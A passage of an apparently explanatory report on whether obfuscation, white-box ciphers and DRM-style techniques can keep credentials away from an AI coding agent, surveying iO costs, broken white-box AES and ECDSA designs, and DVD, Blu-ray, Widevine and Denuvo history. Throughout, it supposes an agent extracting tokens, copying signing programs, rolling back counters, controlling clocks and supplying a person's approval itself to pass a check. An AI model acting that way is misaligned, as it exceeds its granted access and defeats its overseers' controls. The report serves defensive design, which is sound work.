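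The main obstacle had been running such a generator on a hidden seed, which the construction requires. Cryptographers could securely calculate with hidden values only up to degree 2, multiplying at most two of them together. Earlier work had reduced the degree the construction needed to 3, but attackers had broken the tools for degree-3 calculations.

Jain and colleagues used LPN to close the gap. They hide the seed σ by publishing A and b = sA + e + σ, where s is secret and e is zero in most places. Subtracting sA from b leaves σ + e, which matches the seed in most places. Each output bit of the generator depends on only a few seed bits, so most of the output computed from σ + e is correct. A short correction, prepared in advance, fixes the rest. The whole calculation then has only degree 2 in the hidden values.

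The cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine that the result should end any doubt that iO exists. The construction's security is still conditional, since an efficient algorithm for any of the four problems would leave it without a valid security proof. A full-scale quantum computer would break one of them, SXDH. But cryptographers had studied the four problems for years and used them for purposes unrelated to obfuscation, which makes them a much better foundation than the assumptions behind the earlier candidates.

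### What iO costs

The 2020 theorem guarantees only that the obfuscated program is polynomially larger than the original, and a polynomial can grow very fast. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one early line of constructions, a program of size *s* grew to about *s*^10.92, which researchers later reduced to *s*^5. Doubling *s* multiplies the first figure by about 1,900 and the second by 32. Barak described an early implementation that turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes.

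The most visible attempt to build a practical version comes from a team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) starts from functional encryption, as many earlier constructions do. The usual way of turning functional encryption into iO runs the encryption algorithm inside itself once for each input bit. Diamond iO instead uses matrix multiplications, which its designers estimate make that step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The functional encryption is now the bottleneck, and the designers still call iO "far from practical" in the paper's latest revision, from June 2026.

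Diamond iO's faster design also makes its security less certain, because its proof relies on newer assumptions about lattices, including one that the team introduced, and on an idealized model of a hash function. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, discussed recent attacks on a related assumption and ways to avoid them.

*The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast about the team's work, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs would hide the circuit's inner workings just as well and fit in a line of text.

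Even that software was incomplete. In mid-2025, Suegami wrote that it encrypted a built-in key instead of a whole circuit, supported only linear operations in one central step, and used a component that the team had found it couldn't prove secure. Its security settings might also have been too optimistic. Suegami and Bottazzi's *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (November 2025) still listed several major components as missing, including a practical way to run a pseudorandom function on encoded data.

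PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, scheduled obfuscation of programs with inputs of at least 64 bits for the third quarter of 2026. A table listing the output for every 64-bit input would need 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, so obfuscation at that size would do something a table can't. A signing program usually works on a larger input, a 256-bit hash of the message.

Opinions about the overhead differ. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* cites Diamond iO and predicts that the overhead will be "tolerable" for its purposes. The judgement of the people building the software deserves more weight. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin also conceded in June 2026 that secure, usable obfuscation remains out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

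Theorists have made more progress on the size of obfuscated programs. Jain, Jin and colleagues report in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that for programs written as Turing machines, the size of the obfuscated version can depend on the length of the input rather than on how long the program runs. This matters for large programs, but obfuscating even a small one still takes a lot of computation.

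### Programs that output their secrets

Faster obfuscation wouldn't solve the developer's problem, because no obfuscator can hide what a program outputs. Barak illustrates this with a credit card number. A good obfuscator removes the number if it appears only in a comment. But if the program prints the number on input 0, every working obfuscated version prints it too.

The developer's script belongs to the second case because its requests contain the token. The agent can run the script and control the software around it, so it can read the token from a request without understanding the script's code.

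The developer might try to move encryption inside the obfuscated program. Her script normally passes the request to ordinary software, which encrypts it and sends it to the service. If an ideal obfuscator covered the encryption as well, the agent would see only encrypted traffic. The program would have to check the service's identity with its own key, because otherwise an impostor could collect the token. It would also have to derive its encryption keys from a built-in secret that the agent couldn't predict.

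A program like that could in principle prevent the agent from copying the token, but it is far larger than anything anyone can obfuscate today. Even then, the agent could run the program and send requests.

A signing key is easier to protect than a bearer token because it never has to appear in the program's output. Some services accept a digital signature on each request instead of a bearer token, and ideal obfuscation could keep the agent from extracting the signing key.

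Results by Barak and colleagues and by Bitansky and colleagues limit which signing programs can be ideally obfuscated, though. iO would hide the key only as well as the best equivalent program of similar size could.

Hiding the key also doesn't stop the agent from running the program or copying it to another machine. If the program accepts every message, a copy of it is almost as useful as a copy of the key.

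Obfuscation is more useful when the program restricts what it will do, like the one that showed Alice's assistant only her mail about travel. Under ideal obfuscation, the person running such a program couldn't remove the restriction or extract the key. The developer could write a program that signs only requests to submit changes to one repository. The agent could still submit bad changes to that repository, but it couldn't use the program to delete the repository or read another one.

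A program that runs entirely in the agent's environment cannot enforce some rules, such as a limit of ten signatures a day. The program has to store its count in that environment, so the agent can restore an earlier copy of the program along with its old count. The agent may also control the clock the program uses to check the date.

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed one-time programs, which run on a single input and then stop working. They can't consist of software alone, because a user could copy the software before running it. The design adds a simple hardware device that stores pairs of values. For each pair, the user may read one value, and the device then erases the other.

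The author of a one-time program encrypts it so that running it requires one value for each input bit. For a 3-bit input, the device holds three pairs of values, one pair for each bit. A user who wants to run the program on 101 reads the value for 1 from the first pair, the value for 0 from the second, and the value for 1 from the third. The device erases the other three values, and without them the user can't run the program on any other input. Copying the encrypted program doesn't help, because the erased values existed only in the device.

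A developer who wanted to allow twenty signatures could supply twenty one-time signing programs. One-shot signatures similarly limit signing, using a quantum computer. The key is a quantum state that nobody can copy, and signing one message uses it up. Either method limits how many messages the agent can sign, but the agent still chooses the messages unless the signing program restricts which ones it accepts.

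## How have ciphers designed to hide their own keys fared?

The general-purpose obfuscators that theorists have built are still too slow to protect a real key. Since the early 2000s, companies have used a narrower approach that protects only a standard cipher with its key built in. It goes back to *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* by Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002). They worked at Cloakware, a Canadian company, and wanted to hide keys in the software customers use for paid-for music, films and e-books on their own computers. Their example was AES, a widely used standard cipher, with a 128-bit key.

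### Merging the key into tables

An ordinary AES program takes the key as an input, so the key must be in memory in readable form while the program runs. Chow and colleagues remove this input. The vendor gives the key to a generator on its own machine, and the generator writes a version of AES that works only with that key and consists entirely of lookup tables.

The ideal would again be a single table of every possible output, but for AES it would take up about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. Chow and colleagues approximate this ideal with many small tables, each covering part of the calculation.

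A toy cipher with 2-bit values shows how a key can be built into a lookup table. One step of the cipher XORs the input with the key and then applies a public substitution, which turns 00 into 10, 01 into 00, 10 into 11, and 11 into 01. If the key is 11, the XOR flips both bits. The vendor can compute the result for all four inputs in advance and ship only a table of the results.

| Input | After XOR with the key | Plain table | Encoded table |
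| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 11 | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 00 | 10 | 01 |

The key doesn't appear in the plain table, but it's easy to recover. The table turns 00 into 01, and the public substitution gives 01 only for 11, so the key must be 11. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that merging the key into tables provides "essentially no security" by itself.

They therefore scramble the entries with a random encoding. In the last column, 00 has become 11, 01 has become 00, 10 has become 01, and 11 has become 10. Someone who sees only this column learns nothing about the key, because each of the four keys could have produced it under some encoding. The generator writes the next table so that a single lookup undoes the encoding and performs the next step. As a result, the true intermediate value never appears in memory.

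AES-128 works on 16 bytes in ten rounds, so the key goes into 160 tables like this one. Chow and colleagues also encode the input and output of the whole program, which then computes a disguised version of AES. Another part of the system, such as the vendor's server, has to encode the input and decode the output.

### The first break

The encoding protects each table separately, but an attacker who has the program has all of its tables. Suppose the next step of the toy cipher flips the last bit. If the attacker looks up each input in the first table and then looks up the result in the second, the encoding cancels out and the outputs are 00, 10, 01 and 11. Flipping the last bits back gives the plain table, which reveals the key. In the full design, the second table's output has its own encoding, which blocks this shortcut, but combinations of tables still leak information that single tables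 don't.

Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi used such combinations to break the AES design in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (2005), first presented in 2004. They compared the inputs and outputs of entire encoded rounds and used the known structure of AES to work out the encodings. Three consecutive rounds were enough to recover the whole key. The attack takes fewer than 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) and almost no memory, whereas trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. Other cryptanalysts later reduced the number of steps to about 2²² (four million).

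Chow and colleagues had also published a version for DES, an older cipher, but attackers broke it shortly after publication, according to Billet and colleagues. Cryptanalysts also broke later designs. De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel (2013) broke a 2009 successor in *Cryptanalysis of the Xiao–Lai White-Box AES Implementation*. Baek, Cheon and Hong estimated that an attack on their design would take about 2¹¹⁰ steps, but cryptanalysts recovered its key in about 12 seconds on a desktop computer.

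Methods like these require an attacker to know how the program is built. According to Alpirez Bock and colleagues, vendors therefore keep their designs secret and change them after they are broken. This goes against Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

### Correlations that survive the encodings

In 2016 Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen introduced differential computation analysis, an attack that works without knowledge of the design. It adapts a late-1990s attack on smart cards. A card's power consumption depends slightly on the values it processes, so an attacker can measure it over many runs and test guesses about the key against the measurements. With software, the attacker can record the values and memory addresses directly, without measurement noise.

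The method is fast because it tests the key in small pieces. An AES key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values, so testing the bytes separately takes at most 4,096 guesses. For each guess about a byte, the attacker predicts a value that AES would compute for a known input. If the guess is right, the program computes this value in encoded form, and over many runs the recorded data correlate with the predictions. For a wrong guess, the correlation mostly disappears. The attacker doesn't need to know where the value occurs in the program or how the designer encoded it.

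The toy table shows how a correlation can survive an encoding. The last bit of each encoded entry is always the opposite of the last bit of the plain entry, so anyone who can predict one also knows the other. (The toy is too small for this to identify the key, because every wrong key predicts either the same bit or its opposite. The substitution in AES doesn't have this weakness.)

Larger encodings would hide more, but they require much larger tables. A table that XORs two encoded bytes needs 2¹⁶ entries, and AES needs many such tables. Chow and colleagues therefore encoded four bits at a time, which takes only 2⁸ entries per table, and added a second kind of scrambling that mixes bits across larger blocks.

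Alpirez Bock and colleagues, whose 2019 paper extends the 2016 work, proved that with 4-bit encodings the correct guess always produces results from a small, recognizable set of values. Correlations are so common because a random encoding usually fails to remove them. The predicted bit is 1 for eight of the 16 possible 4-bit values, and any chosen bit of the encoded value is also 1 for eight of them. The two bits are uncorrelated only if exactly four values belong to both groups, which happens for a random encoding with probability 70 × 70 / 12,870, or about 38 percent. Some correlation remains in the other 62 percent of cases, and the attacker can check several bits.

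Their paper reports extracting the keys from four public white-box programs for AES and DES. The method fails if a remote server handles an outer disguise on both the input and output. But a program with both disguises no longer computes a standard cipher, which in their view limits its practical use. They also describe fault analysis, in which the attacker disturbs a calculation and learns about the key by comparing the faulty output with the correct one.

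Smart cards mix fresh random numbers into each calculation as a defense. A white-box program can't rely on this because the attacker can disable the source of randomness, as Bos and Michiels point out. The designer has to derive random-looking numbers from the program's input instead, so the program behaves identically each time the attacker repeats an input.

### Four public contests

Companies kept their designs secret, so outsiders had little evidence of how well they worked. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) was the first of four public contests meant to provide that evidence. Designers posted the source code of an AES program containing a key they had chosen, and attackers tried to extract the key. Both could stay anonymous and keep their methods to themselves. Each program had to run within one second and compile to at most 20 megabytes. An entry that stayed unbroken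 for *n* days earned *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so ten days earned 55 points and 28 days earned 406.

| Contest | Program | Entries | Longest survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | almost 5 days |

Attackers eventually broke every 2017 entry. *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) reports 877 separate breaks. Only 13 entries lasted more than a day, and the runner-up lasted 12 days. The winning program, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, had about 28 megabytes of source code. It ran 4,096 AES calculations side by side, three with the real key and the rest with fake ones. Goubin and colleagues were the only team to break it.

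For the second contest, WhibOx (2019) gave small, fast programs more points and added a bonus for decrypting messages. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, report that three entries, all by Biryukov and Udovenko, were still unbroken at the deadline. Attackers broke them in the following days and weeks. According to WhibOx's 2019 results talk, every successful decryption came after a complete break, so nobody found a way to decrypt without the key.

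WhibOx (2021) replaced AES with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm, which is closer to the developer's problem because a signing key can serve as a credential. The results were much worse. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that no entry lasted longer than 35 hours.

One reason is that ECDSA has a second secret to protect. Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns it can calculate the private key from the signature. If a program uses the same number for two different messages, the signatures give two equations with two unknowns, the number and the key. An ordinary program picks the number at random, but the 2021 rules required signatures to be deterministic, so each program had to derive it from the message. Barbu and colleagues broke 60 percent of the entries because different messages led to the same number, and 72 percent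 by exploiting numbers that weren't random enough. In 32 percent of the entries, sensitive values passed unprotected through an outside arithmetic library. Some entries had more than one of these flaws.

*Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, another report on the 2021 contest, proposes ways of masking the sensitive values that should prevent such attacks or at least hinder them. The best entry in the 2024 contest, WhibOx 2024, did last longer. That contest also allowed programs to use randomness, although an attacker could interfere with it. The top two design teams came from IDEMIA, a security company, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, whose team included an independent researcher. They also took the top two places among the attackers, and the scores indicate that each broke the other's best entry. The German team broke 46 of the 47 entries,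 and the rules barred teams from attacking their own.

### Automated attacks on the 2017 entries

All 94 entries in the CHES 2017 contest were broken, but this is weaker evidence about good designs than it seems. In *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*, Alpírez Bock and Treff later tested how many entries automated attacks could break. Differential computation analysis broke 50 without any manual work, but 37 of those were plain AES programs with no white-box protection. The other 13 used code obfuscation or tables in the style of Chow and colleagues.

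Five more entries broke after small manual changes, such as removing dummy operations. Automated fault analysis then broke some of those that had resisted. The 2020 talk reports 14 such breaks, and seven more after manual work, while an earlier talk, *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019), reports seven of each. A more elaborate correlation analysis broke one further entry in about 16 hours. Somebody had broken the same entry during the contest in 78 minutes by other means.

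The strongest designs did much better against automation. Treff lists 12 of the 13 entries that had lasted more than a day as still unbroken at the end of the assessment. People had already broken all 13 during the contest, but apparently only by taking the programs apart by hand. Goubin, Rivain and Wang say the main purpose of current designs is to block automated attacks and so force the attacker into expensive and uncertain reverse engineering. In this report's terms, the best white-box ciphers raise effort. How much they raise it depends on the cost of skilled labour, which AI agents may change.

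### Secret designs in commercial products

A break in a contest proves that a design failed. Survival is weaker evidence that a design is secure, because it also depends on how many people tried to break it, how skilled they were and what they stood to gain. The 2024 contest offered $2,000 in prize money, shared among six winners, while a key that protects a film catalogue or a payment system is worth far more to a thief.

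The contests also can't show how long a commercial product would last. Entrants had to publish their source code, while a vendor normally ships only the compiled program. Teuwen (2016) notes in *Hiding your White-Box Designs is Not Enough* that commercial products rely on unknown designs and add further obfuscation. Products that connect to a server can also use the server to detect fraud or limit the damage. Goubin, Rivain and Wang accept that secrecy can make a product hard to break in practice, because the published attacks on particular designs don't work on an unknown one without changes.

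Differential computation analysis removes part of this advantage because it doesn't depend on the design. Extra layers can still make it harder to use. Barbu and colleagues didn't use it on the 2021 entries because a full record of one three-second run could take many gigabytes, and finding the relevant part would have required slow manual work. Contest entries also had an advantage over products, since padding a program with dummy operations helps in a contest but, as Treff points out, is undesirable in software that people use every day.

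A developer who protects her own signing key with a published white-box tool gains little from secrecy, because the agent can read the tool's source code and the papers about it. The table-based approach is still used, including in 2026 research on protecting AES keys in the gateways that connect unattended sensors and other devices to a network.

### Replacing the program before it breaks

Chow and colleagues thought it "safe to conjecture" that no perfect long-term defence exists. They compared their design to a smart card, which thieves sometimes break but which is secure enough for many purposes. They recommended regular updates, so that each version would only have to survive until the next one. Treff says that in practice the industry calls a design "secure" if it is not broken within a certain number of days. Alpírez Bock and Treff add that each new version should follow a different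 design strategy from the old one.

This suits secrets that soon lose their value. Alpirez Bock and colleagues give the example of a live football match, which few people will pay to watch a month later. They also warn that updates are hard to enforce on devices that are rarely online.

For a credential, the update has to replace the key as well as the code that hides it. Otherwise, an agent can save a copy of the old program and keep working on it until it extracts the current key. If the developer's service lets her replace her signing key every week, a design that takes four weeks to break would protect each key for as long as it is valid, provided the agent is no faster than the contestants of 2017. Replacing keys is less useful for encrypted files, because an agent that extracts an old key later can still open any old files it has copied.

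### Copying the program instead of the key

Chow and colleagues raise the objection that an attacker who can run the decryption program doesn't need the key. They answer that the method is meant mainly for selling media. A customer who has paid for a film is allowed to decrypt it, so she does little harm by continuing to use the program on her own computer. The vendor worries that she will publish the key and let thousands of others watch without paying.

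The developer, however, wants to control what her agent signs. Hiding the key doesn't stop the agent, or anyone it sends the program to, from signing messages until she cancels the key. Copying the program this way, known as code lifting, takes little effort. Billet and colleagues put the total size of the tables in the 2002 AES design at 770,048 bytes, small enough to e-mail as an attachment.

The outer disguise on the program's input and output is one defence against copying, because a stolen copy computes only a disguised version of the cipher, which is useless without the parts that add and remove the disguise. But the agent can copy those parts too if they are on the developer's machine. Putting them on the service's side requires the service to support the scheme, which a code-hosting service that accepts only standard signatures won't do.

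A vendor can also bind the program to one device, so that it won't run elsewhere. Chow and colleagues mention this as a possible addition. If the check is done only in software, though, it runs inside the agent's trust domain, where the agent can alter it. Some vendors aim only to trace leaks. They put a different hidden mark in each copy, so that if one turns up on the internet, they can identify the customer who leaked it.

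Another defence is to make the program too large to copy conveniently. Designers have built ciphers for this purpose, with huge tables generated from a short master key. The program contains only the tables, which effectively become the key. The designers aim for incompressibility, meaning that nobody can replace the tables with something much smaller that does the same job. Uploading a 10-gigabyte program at 20 megabits per second would take more than an hour, and a firewall might flag the traffic, while a 16-byte key fits in a single short message.

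As of January 2023, many ciphers designed to hide their own keys had no publicly known break, while every published white-box design for a standard cipher did. *A Minimal White-Box Dedicated Cipher Proposal Using Incompressible Lookup Tables* (Rodrigues, Dahab and colleagues) reports that these ciphers use more memory and run more slowly than standard ones. They also work only if the other side uses the same cipher, so a developer could adopt one for her own files but not for a service that expects AES or ECDSA.

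Making the program large or binding it to a device only makes it harder to move. The agent, or an outsider who has taken control of the agent, can still use the program on the developer's machine.

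## What happened to secrets built into discs, players and games?

Film studios and game publishers have used white-box ciphers, among other tools, to prevent copying. The wider effort, called digital rights management (DRM), is the longest public test of whether a secret can survive on a machine that its opponent controls. A studio that sells an encrypted film must also supply whatever decrypts it, and the customer owns the machine that does the decrypting. The customer is therefore a white-box attacker, in much the same position as an agent that can open a developer's script. Since the late 1990s, millions of customers have had the opportunity to extract these secrets, and many have had a motive.

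### DVDs and the single break

Film companies introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS) around 1996 to encrypt DVDs. Each licensed player contained a secret key. Every disc stored its own decryption key 409 times, each encrypted with a different player key, so that any licensed player could unlock the disc. In 1999 a few programmers obtained a poorly protected key from a software player and released DeCSS, a program that saved unencrypted copies of films.

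The cipher was also weak. Its 40-bit key had about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough even then for a determined attacker to try them all. Cryptanalysts soon found flaws that made the search much shorter, so attackers could recover keys without taking another player apart.

The studios could do little except go to court. CSS had no practical way to revoke a key, and the discs already in people's homes would have stayed readable anyway. According to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, the code spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

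CSS went unbroken for about three years, which makes it look stronger than it was. Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft pointed out in 2002 that it was broken very soon after compression, storage and bandwidth had improved enough for people to share films online. Before that, a decrypted film was too big to be of much use.

Their paper is best known for its argument about why copy protection fails, which starts from three assumptions. Some fraction of users will be able to copy any widely distributed work, people will copy what interests them if they can, and fast connections link these people to each other. If all three hold, a protection scheme can stop almost every customer from copying a work and still fail, because one person who copies it can supply the rest.

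Suppose breaking a scheme takes $100,000 worth of skilled work. Nobody would spend that to save $20 on a disc. But if 50,000 people each save $20, the total is $1 million, and the person who breaks the scheme may be willing to do it for the reputation.

Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if an attacker who breaks one player can use the same method on all the others. CSS is their main example. In a strong system, each player has to be broken separately, but even that may not protect a film, because the attacker can share the decrypted film instead of the method. How much this sharing matters depends on how fast copies travel. Even a weak system works well if people can only swap discs with a few friends, but a sophisticated one achieves nothing if copies reach everyone at once.

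### Revoking a player

The designers of the next generation of discs expected people to extract keys. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs and the now defunct HD DVD format, replaced the weak cipher with 128-bit AES and added revocation. Each player has its own set of device keys, which it uses with a table on the disc, the media key block, to calculate a key needed to decrypt the film. If someone extracts a player's device keys, the licensing body changes the table on future discs so that those keys can't decrypt them.

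AACS assigns keys to groups of players, because a table with a separate entry for every player in the world would be far too large. It arranges the players at the ends of a branching tree, and a typical group contains every player on one branch except those on one of its sub-branches. Each player stores at most a few hundred keys, from which it can calculate the keys of the groups it belongs to and no others.

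Take eight players, numbered 1 to 8:

- If someone extracts the keys of player 3, new discs carry the media key encrypted for the group "1 to 8 except 3". The other seven players can unlock it with this single entry.
- If player 6 is compromised too, new discs carry two entries, one for "1 to 4 except 3" and one for "5 to 8 except 6".

Shutting out *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries. Shutting out 1,000 players would take no more than 1,999 entries, or about 32 kilobytes of encrypted keys, even if there were billions of other players.

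The first discs went on sale in 2006, and that December a programmer using the name muslix64 released a tool that could decrypt HD DVDs. It contained no keys, but other people soon extracted the keys of individual films from software players. In February 2007 somebody found a processing key, the AACS name for the key of one of these groups. There had been no revocations yet, so a single group covered every player, and this key unlocked all the HD DVD and Blu-ray discs released up to then.

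In April the licensing body and the film industry's trade association began demanding that websites remove the key, a number only 16 bytes long. Their letters drew attention to it, and many people reposted it. The licensing body also revoked the keys of the software players involved, whose makers issued updates. By May a new processing key was circulating, a week before the first discs that used it went on sale.

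The revocation worked, since the old key didn't open the new discs. But it could only help for long if the new key was harder to find than the old one, and the updated players still ran on their owners' computers. Revocation also doesn't protect discs already sold, because nobody can change the tables on them. And the licensing body has to know whose keys to revoke, but it can't learn that from a processing key that all players share.

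A different failure ended revocation in HDCP, a system that encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. HDCP also gave each device its own keys and had a list of revoked devices. The licensing body calculated every device's keys by adding up selected entries from one master key, which was a large table of numbers. Each device's keys therefore revealed some equations relating the table's entries, and cryptographers warned in 2001 that the keys of about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct the table.

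In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it worked. The scheme had lasted about ten years. Anyone with the master key could create keys for devices that had never existed, so there was no point in blacklisting old ones. Later versions of HDCP have a different design, and Intel could threaten to sue manufacturers who used the key, but it couldn't fix the equipment already in use.

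### Two levels of protection for streaming

A streaming service keeps its keys on a licence server rather than on a disc. It sends them to the customer's device when she plays something, so it can refuse a device it no longer trusts. The device still needs its own secret to identify itself and unlock the keys it receives.

Google's Widevine, which Netflix and Disney+ use, has three security levels for storing this secret. At the strongest level, decryption and video processing take place in a trusted execution environment, a part of the device's processor that the ordinary operating system can't read. The weakest level uses only software and, according to *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023), is meant for devices without such an environment.

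Widevine's software-only level has failed several times. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) lists two earlier cases. In 2019 David Buchanan announced that he had broken the version in Chrome on Linux. In late 2020 Tomer Hadad published a browser extension containing a private key he had extracted from a white-box program. Google patched the flaw and demanded that the hosting site remove the extension and all copies.

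Patat and colleagues then recovered the root secret of the software-only version on an older Android phone. They didn't have to defeat the obfuscation, because the software has to load the secret to use it. They had learned how the protocol worked from Widevine's stronger version, whose code was not obfuscated and contained readable debugging messages. Google issued another patch, and the researchers handed over the extracted keys so that the owners could revoke them.

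These repairs are faster than printing new discs, but they share a weakness with DVDs. A given film has the same licence keys on all software-only devices. Patat and colleagues note that this makes the whole level only as secure as its least secure version. An attacker can look for a phone that never received the patch.

Widevine supports high-definition video only on its strongest level, which relies on hardware, so someone who breaks the weaker software level gets an inferior copy. The hardware level can be broken too. In 2021 a researcher, Qi Zhao, showed that he had recovered its corresponding secret from a Pixel 4 phone. But the industry evidently still considers hardware enough of an improvement over software to reserve the better picture for customers whose devices have it.

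Protecting keys well also doesn't help if the content can be obtained another way. Patat and colleagues found that Netflix encrypted its video but not its audio. It relied on keeping the audio's download addresses secret, and anyone with an address could download it from anywhere, without an account, for about 12 hours. Netflix hadn't known this. Six other services they checked did encrypt their audio.

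### Games and the value of a few weeks

Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells game publishers a product that protects the checks in a PC game that confirm the player has a licence. The product is mainly meant to stop people from removing the checks, not to hide a key. Biddle and colleagues expected this to be the easier problem, since software tied to one machine has to resist tampering but doesn't have to keep a secret. But they noted that people had broken every such system released by 2002.

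For years Denuvo did better than that record suggests. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* says that people had considered it difficult or nearly impossible to crack. Denuvo only had to delay cracking, because a game earns most of its money soon after release.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much the delay is worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he used the numbers of user reviews and active players instead. He then compared cracked games with similar games that had not yet been cracked.

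WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports his estimates that a game cracked in its first week earns about 20 percent less than it would have with Denuvo intact, while a crack after six weeks costs about 5 percent and one after twelve weeks close to zero. For a game that would otherwise have earned $50 million, a first-week crack would cost the publisher about $10 million and a crack after six weeks about $2.5 million, so holding out for six weeks would be worth about $7.5 million.

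heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives slightly different figures, with revenue over the first twelve weeks lower by 15 percent on average and 20 percent at the median. It also reports that expensive or well-reviewed games did not fall faster than others. This makes the comparison more convincing. If crackers had gone for the most popular games first, the early cracks would have told us as much about popularity as about piracy. The estimates still depend on how well reviews and player counts track sales, and they cover only publishers who had chosen to pay for Denuvo. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove it after twelve weeks at little cost and might please some customers by doing so.

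Many new games no longer get those weeks. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that in late 2025 pirates created a bypass that runs at the deepest level of the player's system and intercepts and answers Denuvo's checks. Because the bypass controls what the protected program can observe about the machine, it doesn't have to take Denuvo's protection apart. TechSpot reported that bypasses for *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert*, two big 2026 releases, appeared within hours. Later that year pirates could bypass every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality, according to their own tracking list, cited in The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game*.

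Volckmann's figures would put such games at the costly end of his range, but the bypass may do less damage than an early crack did in his sample. To use it, people have to switch off some of Windows' security features and give a stranger's software control of their computer. Many prefer a conventional crack, which removes the checks from the game. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that one anonymous person, voices38, released five conventional cracks in a single day in September 2026.

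Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, told reporters that it was working on a technical countermeasure. In September 2026 Denuvo also sued voices38 in a US court over 26 games. Van der Sar notes that the list was already out of date when Denuvo filed it. DenuvOwO, a group that released the deeper kind of bypass, closed the same month while facing legal action by Irdeto, but cracks kept appearing (Tagliaferri, *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*). By 28 November Denuvo had still not identified voices38 through its requests for information (Sobiraj, 2026, *Denuvo versus voices38*). It planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next.

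### From film keys to tokens

Biddle and colleagues explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument, because the owners of such secrets don't distribute them to thousands of strangers. A developer's token is the same kind of secret. Only one developer has it, and a copy gives access only to what she can access, so there is no large group of customers who want someone to extract it.

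This protects her less than it seems to if she hides the token with a popular tool. Her token is unique, but the tool uses the same hiding method for every user. Anyone who published a way to undo that method would expose every token hidden with it, just as one successful attack on a DVD player exposed every DVD.

She can also revoke her token much more effectively than a studio can revoke a key. Once she cancels it, every copy stops working, including copies nobody knows about, whereas AACS could not stop a leaked key from decrypting discs already sold. But she has to notice the theft first, and someone who reads her private repositories with a stolen token has good reason to hide it, unlike pirates, who advertise their films.

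The largest difference is how the harm builds up over time. A publisher loses sales gradually as copies spread, and can profit from a scheme that fails for some customers or fails after three months. With a bearer token, an attacker can do the worst damage in the first minute, for example by copying all the private code the token gives access to. Volckmann's estimates fall because games sell less as they age, whereas a token keeps its full value until it expires. Delaying extraction by six weeks therefore saves a publisher money but doesn't protect a token that is valid for a year, if the agent has that long to work on it.

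Satellite television is a closer parallel, because its operators change their broadcast keys every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, since a pirate can record the encrypted broadcast and decrypt it when the key arrives. Short lifetimes work better for tokens, because the service refuses an expired token even if a thief has saved a copy.

Short-lived tokens work only if the agent can't get the next token as easily as the last. If the developer's script fetches a new token every hour but hides each one the same way, an agent that has worked out the method can read every later token as soon as it arrives. The AACS licensing body had the same problem in 2007, when it replaced the processing key but still depended on software players that their owners could study.

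Each AACS player had separate keys, so one player's keys could be revoked without affecting the rest. A developer who gives each agent its own token gets the same benefit, plus a record of which agent's token was misused. A token that can create other tokens resembles the HDCP master key. Cancelling it may not be enough if a thief has already used it to make more, so it should not be kept on a machine where an agent works.

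Widevine's lower picture quality suggests limiting what a secret can unlock when it can't be well protected. If the developer must leave a token where her agent can read it, she can at least use one limited to a single repository.

The Denuvo bypass is relevant to checks that run alongside the agent, such as a script that is supposed to confirm a person's approval before it uses the token. An agent that controls the script's environment can supply the approval itself without changing the script.

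## When does encrypting a stored credential stop an agent?

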